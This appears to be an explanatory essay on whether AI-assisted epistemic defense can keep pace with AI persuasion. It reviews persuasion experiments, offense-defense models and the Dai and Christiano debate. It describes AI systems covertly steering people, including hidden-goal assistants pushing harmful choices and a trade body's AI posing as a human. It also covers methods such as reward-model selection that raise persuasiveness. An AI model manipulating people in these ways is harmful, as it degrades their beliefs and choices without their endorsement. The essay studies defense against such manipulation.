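# The Offense-Defense Balance Between AI Persuasion and AI-Assisted Epistemic Defense

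## What would it mean for defense to keep up with AI persuasion?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, value or do. AI can also help people defend themselves against persuasion by checking claims, supplying what a message left out, warning of tricks, or screening out the message. It is an open question whether persuasion or defense will gain more as AI systems improve. The answer matters for elections and shopping, and for slower processes such as how a person or a society decides what to value.

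Suppose a woman who eats meat has begun to doubt whether she should. Over some weeks she talks the question through with an AI adviser she pays for, and she also reads and posts in an online forum about food. A livestock trade body runs its own AI in that forum under an ordinary-sounding name. The trade body's AI has only one goal, which is to convince her that there is nothing wrong with her diet. It can talk to her every evening, record what troubled her, and produce a study or a story to answer each worry. Current technology is capable of this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models in text conversations already shift opinions on policy further than champion debaters do.

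The woman is a deliberator, meaning a person or group trying to reach a considered judgment, especially about values. The trade body is the attacker, meaning anyone, human or AI, who uses AI to move a deliberator toward a conclusion chosen in advance. An attacker's conclusion may be right or wrong. An animal-rights group that used AI in the same way to push her toward the opposite conclusion would also be an attacker, even if it were right about meat. Her adviser is a defensive AI, which works for her by advising on, checking, annotating or filtering what reaches her.

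### Telling manipulation from other persuasion

Persuasion includes both fair and unfair influence through communication, and people want some of it, as when they go looking for arguments. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) divide persuasion by how it works. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach, for example, may cite the proven benefits of exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. They also acknowledge that rational persuasion can lead to harm. Good reasons might convince someone to serve a child a nutritious meal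 that the child is allergic to, if nobody has mentioned the allergy.

That definition concerns the process, while the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, focuses on the person's resulting beliefs and choices. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which she has seen all the publicly available information relevant to the question and has had enough time to think, given how hard the question is. It is manipulative if it does the same to her choices.

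Suppose the woman thinks there is a 40 percent chance that farmed chickens suffer badly, but would put it at 60 percent under semi-ideal conditions. Under the test, a message that lowers her estimate to 30 percent is deceptive, and one that raises it to 55 percent is not. A message that raises it to 90 percent is also deceptive, even though it moves her in the right direction, because it leaves her 30 points from her considered estimate, when she started 20 points away.

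Tarsney's test has several advantages. It doesn't require settling whether an AI system has intentions. It also catches messages that are true but misleading, such as an advertisement for a car that won a safety award that doesn't mention that a rival won a more credible one. And because the test takes its standard from the deliberator herself, it rules out deceiving people for their own good, for instance by hiding a vaccine's side effects to preserve their justified belief in vaccines.

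Philosophers often judge influence against idealized deliberation, the reasoning that a person or society would carry out under good conditions. In the strongest versions, those conditions include full information, faultless rationality and unlimited time. Tarsney deliberately asks for much less, hence the "semi", so that experimenters could put real people in something close to the required conditions and see what they conclude. This is harder for moral questions, because settling the ethics of eating animals could take a lifetime, while an afternoon may be enough to choose a car. The public record that the woman would study also contains whatever the trade body has published. The test's results are therefore fairly firm for purchases and factual claims, but much less firm for values.

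Judging a message by its process can also give a different result from judging it by its outcome. Flattery that nudges the woman toward the view she would have reached anyway counts as manipulation for El-Sayed and colleagues but passes Tarsney's test, while a sincere but lopsided reading list can fail Tarsney's test without counting as manipulation for El-Sayed and colleagues. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured process and outcome separately in studies with 10,101 people and found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it influenced them. A defense that only counts such cues could therefore miss the messages that do harm. A usable definition has to include both process and outcome: manipulation is persuasion that works by misleading people or exploiting their weaknesses, so that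 they would not endorse the change if they understood how it came about.

### The offense-defense balance

The idea of an offense-defense balance comes from security studies. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, informally define it as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. They credit the political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote on the subject in 1978, with separating two components. One is whether a defender must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar spent on attack. The other is the advantage of moving first. Garfinkel and Dafoe focus on relative spending, and they insist that any balance is relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. For example, a trade body trying to persuade one woman may face quite different odds from a government trying to persuade a whole electorate.

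Their formal version starts from a function F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. Two measures follow from it. The first is the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacking investment that would achieve a fixed level of success, so a larger figure means an easier attack. The second is the attacker's expected success at a fixed ratio of the two investments. With that ratio set near one, the second measure is the most natural reading of "offense-defense balance" for persuasion. It then measures how much an attacker gains for a given effort when the defender makes a comparable effort.

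Both measures can change as the two sides spend more, even if the ratio of their spending stays the same. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, attacker and defender search independently, and the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If there are N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, the attacker expects A × (N − D) / N usable ones. With ten flaws, and each unit of effort finding one, the attacker expects 1.6 usable flaws when both sides spend two units; at five units each, 2.5; at eight, 1.6 again; and at ten, none. Equal increases in investment help the attacker at first, because the defender still misses many of the flaws the attacker finds, and later help the defender, who has by then found most of them.

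Garfinkel and Dafoe identify conditions that are together sufficient for this pattern. Full coverage of a weak point must make an attack there fail, and the defender must be able to afford full coverage everywhere. If the defender spends less, some gap must remain for the attacker to exploit, and the attack as a whole must succeed only if it succeeds somewhere. Missile defense probably doesn't meet the condition about full coverage, because interceptors crowd and endanger one another long before there are enough of them to provide it, so more missiles on both sides mean more hits.

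They leave attacks that work by deceiving people, such as phishing, to future work, so any application to persuasion is an extrapolation. In persuasion, the weak points would be a person's biases, the gaps in her knowledge, and the times when she is tired. If that list were finite, and if a warning at each point reliably protected her, then heavy investment on both sides should eventually favor the defense. Both conditions are doubtful. The trade body's system can compose a new argument every night, and people sometimes yield despite a warning. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), when users had a second model that privately flagged manipulation, the manipulating model still succeeded 30.4 percent of the time, down from 65.4 percent.

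In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a model of AI in cybersecurity, the attacker also gains from degrading the defenses already in place. The return on attack therefore rises with the defender's spending, and a defender who starts out ahead can lose that lead by investing. The parallel in persuasion would be a trade body that studies which messages popular advisers let through. The trade body would gain more from this as more people relied on those advisers. Because "offense-defense balance" has many meanings, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that asking what would shift the balance is more useful than asking which side leads.

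The relative ability of the two AI systems might shift the balance between persuasion and defense. Tarsney observes that people's roughly equal intellectual and communicative powers have always limited how far they can exploit one another by subtle means. An AI attacker removes that limit, and a defensive AI might restore it by proxy. Even under capability parity, where the defensive AI is as capable and well informed as the attacker's, the contest need not be even, because the attacker picks the topic and the moment while the defensive AI has to judge whatever turns up. Many people will also have no defensive AI, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) treats it as trivial that the attacker is favored when there is some investment in attack and none in defense.

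The analogy fails most seriously because the defenders have different goals. In the models of invasion and hacking, the defender loses nothing by stopping every intruder. An adviser that blocked every argument about meat would fully protect the woman from the trade body, but she would no longer be deliberating. Good arguments and manipulation reach her through the same channel, sometimes in the same message, so her defense has to let the good arguments in. An adviser that blocked everything would still do well on a score that counts only the attacker's failures.

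### Why values raise the stakes

The case for worrying about this on the scale of a society comes largely from the "long reflection" proposed by the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. In this period, a humanity already secure against extinction would work out its values before making irreversible decisions. The economist Robin Hanson's critical post, *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, quotes MacAskill as saying that people would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing, then build a society that reflects as much as it can and keeps as many options open as possible. In a passage from *The Precipice* that opens the essay *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord imagines people with time to work out what they truly desire and which future would best realize humanity's potential. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* lists suggested lengths from Ord's centuries to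 MacAskill's "perhaps" a million years.

A society in that position has a great deal to lose from manipulation, because people may find it harder to recover from a change to their values than from a bad purchase. In one of the situations that Wachowiak and colleagues simulated, an AI broker steers an investor into a fund with high fees. She still wants a good return, so when her statements arrive she can see that she did badly and go elsewhere next time. But if a campaign changes what she cares about, it also changes the standard she would use to notice the damage. If someone later asks whether she regrets the change, she will judge it by her new values and may well say no.

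False beliefs look easier to reverse than changes in values. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had an AI argue people into conspiracy theories, then had its false claims rebutted in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points on a 100-point scale, to below its level before the first conversation. That correction could target specific false claims, but a campaign that tries to change values through emphasis, sympathy and repetition may contain none. Changes in values can sometimes be reversed too, since people do leave cults and disown what they believed there. But even a small risk of a permanent change adds up over a very long period. If a society ran a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of a manipulated shift that nothing later undid, the chance of at least one over a thousand years would be about 63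 percent.

Sealing a society off from persuasion would also defeat the purpose. A reviewer in Prospect broadly agrees with MacAskill's answer to the danger that one set of values becomes permanent, and wants a society that prizes moral exploration and lets opinions compete. Members of such a society must keep hearing from people who want to change their minds.

### How to measure a defense

The obvious measure is how often the attacker succeeds with and without the defense. Wachowiak and colleagues count an attack as successful when the person's final decision matches the attacker's hidden goal. This is easy to score, but some people would have made that choice anyway, so the success rate must be compared with how often people make the same choice when no attacker has approached them.

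False positives are harmless or valuable messages that the defense treats as manipulation. One can count the wrongly flagged messages, but counting the good decisions that the warnings prevent is closer to what matters. If the woman ignores a needless warning, she loses only a moment, but if she heeds it, she may reject a good argument. In the warden experiment, honest assistants guided people to the appropriate choice 8.6 percentage points less often when the warning model was present.

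Both sides also use resources. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot cost $48 to $74, against $100 by ordinary campaign methods. The estimate includes the cost of getting people to engage at all, which laboratory studies leave out. If every attempt costs the same, a defense that cuts the success rate from 65.4 to 30.4 percent slightly more than doubles the attacker's cost per success. A defense that makes people harder to reach could have the same effect without making anyone better at resisting. Defense takes computing power and the user's time and attention, and its false positives can make users miss good advice.

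Whether a person would endorse the change afterward is the hardest thing to measure and, for values, the most important. Tarsney proposes comparing people's baseline views, their views after exposure to an AI system, and the views they endorse under conditions as close to semi-ideal as experimenters can manage. He estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model. For values, the third measurement should come from similar people whom the attacker never reached, because a successful attack could bias its victims' later reflection. Asking people whether they liked the conversation cannot replace this comparison. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more, when it promoted conspiracy theories than when it debunked them.

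Whether a defense keeps people from changing their minds is a poor test of it, though a much simpler one. In the same experiments, an AI arguing against a conspiracy theory lowered belief in it by 12.1 points on average, and the same AI arguing in favor raised belief by 13.6. About nine in ten of the theories were false, so a defense that kept people from changing their minds would have blocked the correction along with the deception.

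A steady opinion also doesn't prove that the attacker failed. The woman in the forum eats meat, and the trade body wants her to carry on. If her view hasn't changed after three months, a count of changed minds would treat that as a success for her adviser, even though the trade body may have got what it paid for. She needs the adviser to help her get closer to the view she would hold if she had the evidence and time to think, which may or may not be her current view.

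## How well do AI systems persuade people now?

Most of the evidence on how well AI persuades people without a defense comes from experiments with the same basic design. People rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk by text with an AI instructed to change their minds, and then rate the statement again. A control group has a conversation about a neutral topic or no conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in points. A single conversation often has a large effect by this measure, but the few studies that follow people for longer find much smaller effects.

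### Contests with expert humans

Until recently, AI systems were about as persuasive as people on average, according to a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 cited in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). The results varied a lot with the model, the topic and the format.

In the most demanding comparison since then, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat champion debaters. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people each had a live text conversation with either an AI or a human persuader, without knowing which. In three of the experiments, each conversation was about one of ten UK policy proposals, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

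The researchers gave the human experts a lot of help. The debaters voted on which policies everyone would argue about, and they had paid research time and practice conversations. The best-performing experts won prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters earned a further bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI.

| Persuaders | Background and preparation | Average shift (points) |
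|---|---|---|
| 132 crowdworkers | Representative of the UK; no preparation | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 crowdworkers in a persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semifinalists or better at major international competitions, including four world champions; three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
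| AI models | Instructions to argue from facts and evidence | about 13 |

The AI was more persuasive than humans on all ten issues. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap, first by coaching 43 of the debaters for eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could talk to the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterward, they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness improved by one point, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

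Limiting the AI's reply length and speed worked much better. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

This suggests that the AI wins by supplying more material. Its conversations contained about 37 checkable factual claims when it was unrestricted and about 12 when it was slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with whether the listener thought the persuader had made things up.

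It is less clear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing its contents. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, though the last would be the most worrying for someone trying to reflect.

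The fourth experiment tested behavior by letting people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The stakes were low because the researchers provided the money, but the canvassers were working for the cause they knew best.

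Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also gave participants a second chance to donate and found no lasting effect from either the AI or the human persuaders.

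### Training a model to persuade

The models in those contests were general-purpose systems prompted to persuade. An attacker could instead optimize a model for persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested ways of doing this with 76,977 UK adults, using 19 models and 707 political issues.

The first method, fine-tuning a model to imitate about 9,000 persuasive conversations, made no significant difference. The second was to train a separate "reward model" on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener. At each turn the persuading model generated at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for open-source models. It raised a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024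 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, about 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the choice between them to matter much.

Model size mattered less than one might expect. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's later training were 3.5 points apart. The exact figures apply to models from early 2025, but the pattern is bad news for defenders who hope that safeguards at the leading companies will be enough. The livestock trade body could use a small open model, which no company monitors, and lose only part of the persuasive effect.

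Persuasion also depended on the prompt. Of eight strategies, telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that work more directly on values did worse than that simple instruction: moral reframing, which restates a position in terms of the listener's own moral commitments, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences before making a case. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments in four countries in which chatbots often moved opposition voters by 10 points or more. These chatbots also persuaded people by making many claims in support of a candidate's policies, with little sign of psychological trickery. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen,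 Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that frontier models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

### The cost in accuracy

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81 percent of the claims in the 2025 experiments were accurate. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 percent to 62 percent. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the open-source models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points. The researchers also estimated that a system combining the best model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5, and that nearly 30 percent of its claims would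 be inaccurate.

The evidence mostly suggests that the falsehoods are not what persuades people. When the researchers explicitly told a large model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims so quickly.

Conspiracy theories seem to be different. Costello and colleagues found that simply telling a model to use only accurate information made it far worse at promoting them. The two results may differ because some positions have more true material to support them than others. An advocate of a tax cut can make many true points, so making things up adds little, while someone arguing that the moon landings were faked quickly runs out of them. If that is right, a rule against lying constrains an attacker most when the attacker's conclusion is plainly false. It would do less to constrain a debate about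 whether to eat meat, where both the trade body and the animal-rights group could fill months of conversation with accurate statements.

### Personalization

So far, tailoring messages to the individual has made them only slightly more persuasive in experiments, though it is what many people worry about most. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the person's initial rating and written reasons for it, and in some versions also trained them on nine facts such as age, gender and party. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages had little more effect than a single generic one.

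Argyle and colleagues found that interaction with the AI also added little, but Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. In a conversation, even a model that starts with no profile can respond to what the person has just said, so the personalization comparison measures only what the profile adds to that.

A short profile also captures little of what a long-term companion would know. After three months of evening conversations with the woman in the forum, the trade body's system would have a record of which arguments had troubled her and which had reassured her. None of these experiments tested the effect of that kind of knowledge. An attacker might also gain more from choosing whom to approach than from tailoring the message. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026)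 found that people whose opinions moved more tended to be more trusting of AI, more agreeable, more extraverted and higher in "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy thinking things through.

### Assistants with hidden goals

In most of the policy experiments, the AI argued openly for a position, but an assistant that seems to be helping can be more harmful. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional difficulties, each with one good option and three harmful ones. One group had a neutral assistant. A second had an assistant that covertly tried to steer them to a harmful option, and a third had an assistant with the same hidden aim and a list of established manipulation tactics.

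In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 42 percent of cases with either manipulative assistant and 12.8 percent with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, the rate was about 60 percent with either manipulative assistant. Sabour and colleagues give two financial figures for the neutral assistant, 35.8 percent in their abstract and 28.3 percent in their results, but both are well below 60 percent.

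Giving the manipulative assistant a list of tactics didn't make it much more effective, and it made the manipulation easier to spot. In the financial scenarios, 28.9 percent of people who used the assistant with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2 percent of those who used the assistant with only the hidden aim. Large majorities still found both assistants helpful. A defense that looks for known tactics would work best against the assistant with the list, which people already found more suspicious.

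In a larger experiment, reported in Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026), 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot had instructions to promote the worse fund, the share who chose the better one fell from 64 to 34 percent. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their answer made no difference. People evidently need to see what is wrong with the advice itself, not just have a reason to be suspicious.

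### Covert persuasion over weeks

The best evidence against alarm is a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

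Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. That seems right for elections, where attention is scarce. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also regards attention as the harder problem. Tadepalli argues that there is no evidence that AI persuasion works outside experiments.

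But the result doesn't show that covert persuasion is weak when people want to discuss the topic. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails may give it few openings to discuss economic policy. The woman in the forum, by contrast, brings up meat every evening because she is trying to answer a question about it, and people engaged in a long reflection would do the same with questions about values. Their situation combines the attention of the open conversation with the duration of the covert one, which the experiment tested separately.

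Other studies of repeated or lasting influence have mixed results. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* found that people's convictions still depended partly on their initial views, even after repeated conversations. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with an AI could reduce people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, but couldn't increase it. That could be enough for the trade body, which only has to make the woman less sure of her doubts.

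### Arguing back

People may also resist an AI less than a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who took the other side. An AI wrote all of the partner's replies, but some participants believed the partner was human. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed they were talking to a person.

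Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little chance of changing an AI's. They therefore don't bother to argue, so they don't strengthen their own view by rehearsing the reasons for it. The results of three variations fit this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told people that the AI could be persuaded or gave them the goal of persuading it, and it disappeared when people received a message they couldn't answer. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes related experiments in which people were more receptive to opposing political messages when they believed an AI had written them.

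This can't be the main reason why AI was more persuasive than the debaters, since Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell people whom they were talking to. But it has an awkward consequence for defense. The woman may well argue with the trade body's system, which poses as a human in the forum, but she may accept what her adviser tells her with less resistance because it is openly an AI.

### What a defender would have to counter

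Making many factual claims is the best-documented source of AI's persuasive power, and also the easiest to check. A person can't keep up with checking 37 claims in 15 minutes, but an AI with web access can. Checking would still leave much of the persuasive power. The maximally persuasive system that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 would make about 22 claims per conversation. If a checker removed every inaccurate claim, about 15 would remain, nearly three times as many as in the average conversation they studied. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

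What remains could still mislead by omission. To catch that, a defensive AI has to know what the attacker left out and judge whether it matters, which requires understanding the whole question. Slowing the conversation down is cruder and would slow an honest teacher just as much, but it has direct experimental support, since it reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 4 points.

Misplaced trust is harder to deal with, because the problem may be the person's relationship with the AI rather than any particular sentence. The fund experiment suggests that disclosing a conflict of interest isn't enough. Tomaino's results suggest that getting people to argue again, for instance by asking them to try to change the AI's mind, is more promising.

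Slow influence is the hardest to detect. A shift of 1 percentage point shows up in an experiment with thousands of people, but in one person it would be indistinguishable from ordinary day-to-day changes in her answers. To detect it, a defender would need months of records and some idea of how her views would have developed without the attacker.

No study has measured how years of AI influence affect people's deepest values. The longest persuasion effort in these experiments lasted eight weeks and concerned economic policy, and the longest follow-up came about ten months after the conversations. Extrapolating from these results depends on whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which Hackenburg and colleagues list as an open question. If each weekly conversation produced a lasting shift of 1.9 points and the shifts added up, a person would move almost 50 points in half a year.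 If each conversation only restored what had faded since the last, that person might never move much beyond the 13 points gained in the first.

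## Can a defender as capable as the attacker recognize manipulation?

Suppose the woman's adviser is as capable as the trade body's system and knows as much about her. The contest may still be uneven, because the two systems have different tasks. The trade body's system has to find messages that move her, while her adviser has to work out which of those messages should not move her. Wei Dai and Paul Christiano did much to shape the theoretical debate about whether the adviser's task is harder, mostly in posts and comments from 2018 to 2021. Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, thinks the attacker has an edge. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks a defender of equal ability can in principle keep up.

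### Why the attacker's task looks easier

In 2018 Dai described a world with many AI systems, some working for particular owners. Each owner could gain by using AI to shift other people's values in a convenient direction, even if the victims lost more than the owner gained. Dai argued that attack would be easier than defense because an attacker can measure success by checking whether the target has accepted the new values or started acting in the attacker's interest. Machine learning works well with a clear score to improve, so AI systems should learn manipulation fairly easily. A defender has no such score, because it is unclear how to distinguish manipulation from useful information or discussion. People could cut off all outside contact, but Dai thought this would badly damage their moral development.

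The attacker's training data would be cheap. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes, drawing heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas, calculated that a developer with $100 million could pay people $20 an hour to have 30 million ten-minute chats with a system and then report their opinions. At that rate, about $3.33 per chat, the 56,000 conversations behind the reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained in 2025 would cost less than $200,000.

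The defender needs different labels that record whether the listener would endorse the change on reflection. Tarsney's estimate suggests that these would take far more work to collect. Barnes draws a similar contrast between persuading and explaining, since anyone can report whether an argument convinced them, but it may take an expert to check whether an explanation is correct. Dai thinks this gap is largest in philosophy, where people can still easily say whether an argument persuaded them but have little idea what would make it correct.

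But the attacker's score measures what people say just after a conversation. Barnes points out that this isn't necessarily what they believe, and that lasting changes are harder to measure. Judging by the follow-up to the 2026 policy experiments, a system trained on immediate ratings would mostly learn to produce changes that fade. An attacker that wants lasting changes has to wait months for each result, unless it runs a product that people already talk to every day. Dai's argument is therefore somewhat more convincing for quick changes in stated opinion than for changes in deeply held values.

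Manipulation is hard for the defender to recognize even on simple factual questions. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, citing the selective use of facts as an example. If the trade body posts only accurate studies and leaves out unfavorable ones, each post could have come from an honest member of the forum.

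### Simple goals and complicated values

Dai also claimed that agents with simple goals would have a substantial advantage over people whose values are complex and uncertain, both in changing others' values and in protecting their own. He meant AIs with goals of their own and AIs working for users who think their values are simple.

He didn't explain the claim at length, but it might hold for two reasons. The trade body's system can score every message by whether the woman goes on eating meat, while her adviser has to consider animal suffering, her health, her family's cooking and the livelihoods of farmers, and she hasn't decided how much each of these matters. A simple goal is also easier to protect. An agent that is certain of its goal can treat every attempt to change that goal as an attack, but the woman wants some attempts to change her mind to succeed.

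Christiano took seriously a related worry that it might be easier to convince people of a simple ideology, such as "maximize the complexity of the universe", than of subtler values. If so, people with subtler values couldn't match the ideology's success by campaigning in the same way. Christiano credited Dai with emphasizing this worry.

The experiments on policy opinions provide little evidence on this, since the persuaders argued about proposals that could be stated in one sentence. The disadvantage also depends on the question. The adviser needs to understand the woman's values to judge whether a moving story about a farmer should count as a reason, but not to check whether a study of chicken welfare exists.

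### Predicting what a message will do

Christiano's main reply came in 2021, after Dai asked how people in a future full of persuasive AI would avoid manipulative messages. Christiano imagined that automated systems would look at most messages first and tell the reader what effect each one was intended to have. To manipulate someone, he argued, an attacker must be able to predict that a message will probably produce a certain reaction for reasons the reader wouldn't endorse, and a similarly smart defender can predict this too. He concluded that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing it. The argument is clearest when the attacker generates many messages and picks the one it expects to work best, because an equally capable defender looking at that message will make the same prediction.

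On this view the adviser can forecast what the woman will believe after reading a message and ask whether careful thought would have led her to the same belief, so it doesn't need a general definition of manipulation or a list of tricks. If the message would lead her to a false belief, the adviser can explain the error, and if it contains a threat, the adviser can help her follow her preferred policy for dealing with threats. Christiano thought it better to look at the effects of what someone says than to guess whether the speaker is malicious. Dai had suggested a different filter, which would flag anything the speaker would be unlikely to say naturally.

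Christiano acknowledged that the defender has the harder position, but he thought defenders had advantages too, such as being able to require senders to put down deposits or accept legal liability. Overall, he thought in 2021 that civilization might fail to cope with the problem, but that the problem "doesn't seem particularly hard in principle."

This argument overlooks that the attacker needs only a forecast, while the defender must also judge whether the woman would endorse the reasons for the change. Suppose both systems predict that a farmer's story about his hens will reduce her doubts about meat by 10 points. The trade body can post the story on that basis, but the adviser still has to decide whether the story is a good reason for her to doubt less. An attacker that sends whatever works will send both good and bad reasons without having to tell them apart. So a defender that forecasts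 as well as the attacker may still be unable to make that judgment.

### What the attacker can't predict

Christiano also described a simple case in which parity does protect the defender's conclusions. Let X be the judgment the woman would reach through idealized deliberation, expressed as a number, such as the weight from 0 to 100 she would give to the suffering of chickens. Let X′ be the judgment she actually reaches after reading and arguing in the forum. The adviser can't observe X, so it uses X′ as evidence to form its own best estimate, X″, which it acts on when it plans her meals. The trade body sends a message, M, to distort X′, hoping to distort X″ as well.

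Christiano states, without writing out a proof, that if the adviser knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't predict which way X″ will move. This follows from the standard rule of probability that a rational agent's expected future belief equals its present belief. Suppose the adviser's estimate is 60, and it expects a forthcoming study to change this to either 80 or 40. It must then consider the two outcomes equally likely. If it thought 80 was more likely, its average future estimate would be above 60, and it should already have raised its present estimate.

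K denotes everything the attacker knows when it chooses the message, and E[X | K] denotes the expected value of X given that knowledge.

1. The attacker chooses M using only K, so the choice tells someone who already knows K nothing more about X. In symbols, E[X | K, M] = E[X | K].
2. The adviser knows K and perhaps some other things, L. After it has seen the message and the woman's reaction, its estimate is X″ = E[X | K, L, M, X′].
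3. The attacker doesn't know L or X′ yet, so it has to average over the possibilities. By the rule about expected beliefs, E[X″ | K, M] = E[X | K, M], which by step 1 equals E[X | K].

The last expression doesn't contain M, so whatever the trade body sends, it should expect the adviser's estimate to equal, on average, the trade body's own best estimate of X. The same reasoning gives the same average for the adviser's estimate before the message, so the expected change is zero. For example, if the trade body expects a story about a bankrupt farmer to move the woman by 10 points for bad reasons, the adviser expects this too and corrects for it.

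The result needs several assumptions:

- **There is a fixed X, and the message doesn't change it.** Christiano acknowledged that nobody has a definition of the idealized process. If several fair processes would lead the woman to different conclusions, there is no single target to estimate.
- **The adviser knows all of K.** That includes the attacker's records of how she reacts, anything it has learned from other people, the fact that it is an attacker, and how it chose the message.
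- **Both sides start from the same probabilities.** If the adviser had a bias that the attacker knew about, the attacker could predict its errors and exploit them.
- **The adviser reasons perfectly from what it knows.** Real systems only approximate this.
- **The adviser's estimate determines what happens.** Christiano noted that a real AI's deference to its user would be quite different from simply treating her judgment as evidence.

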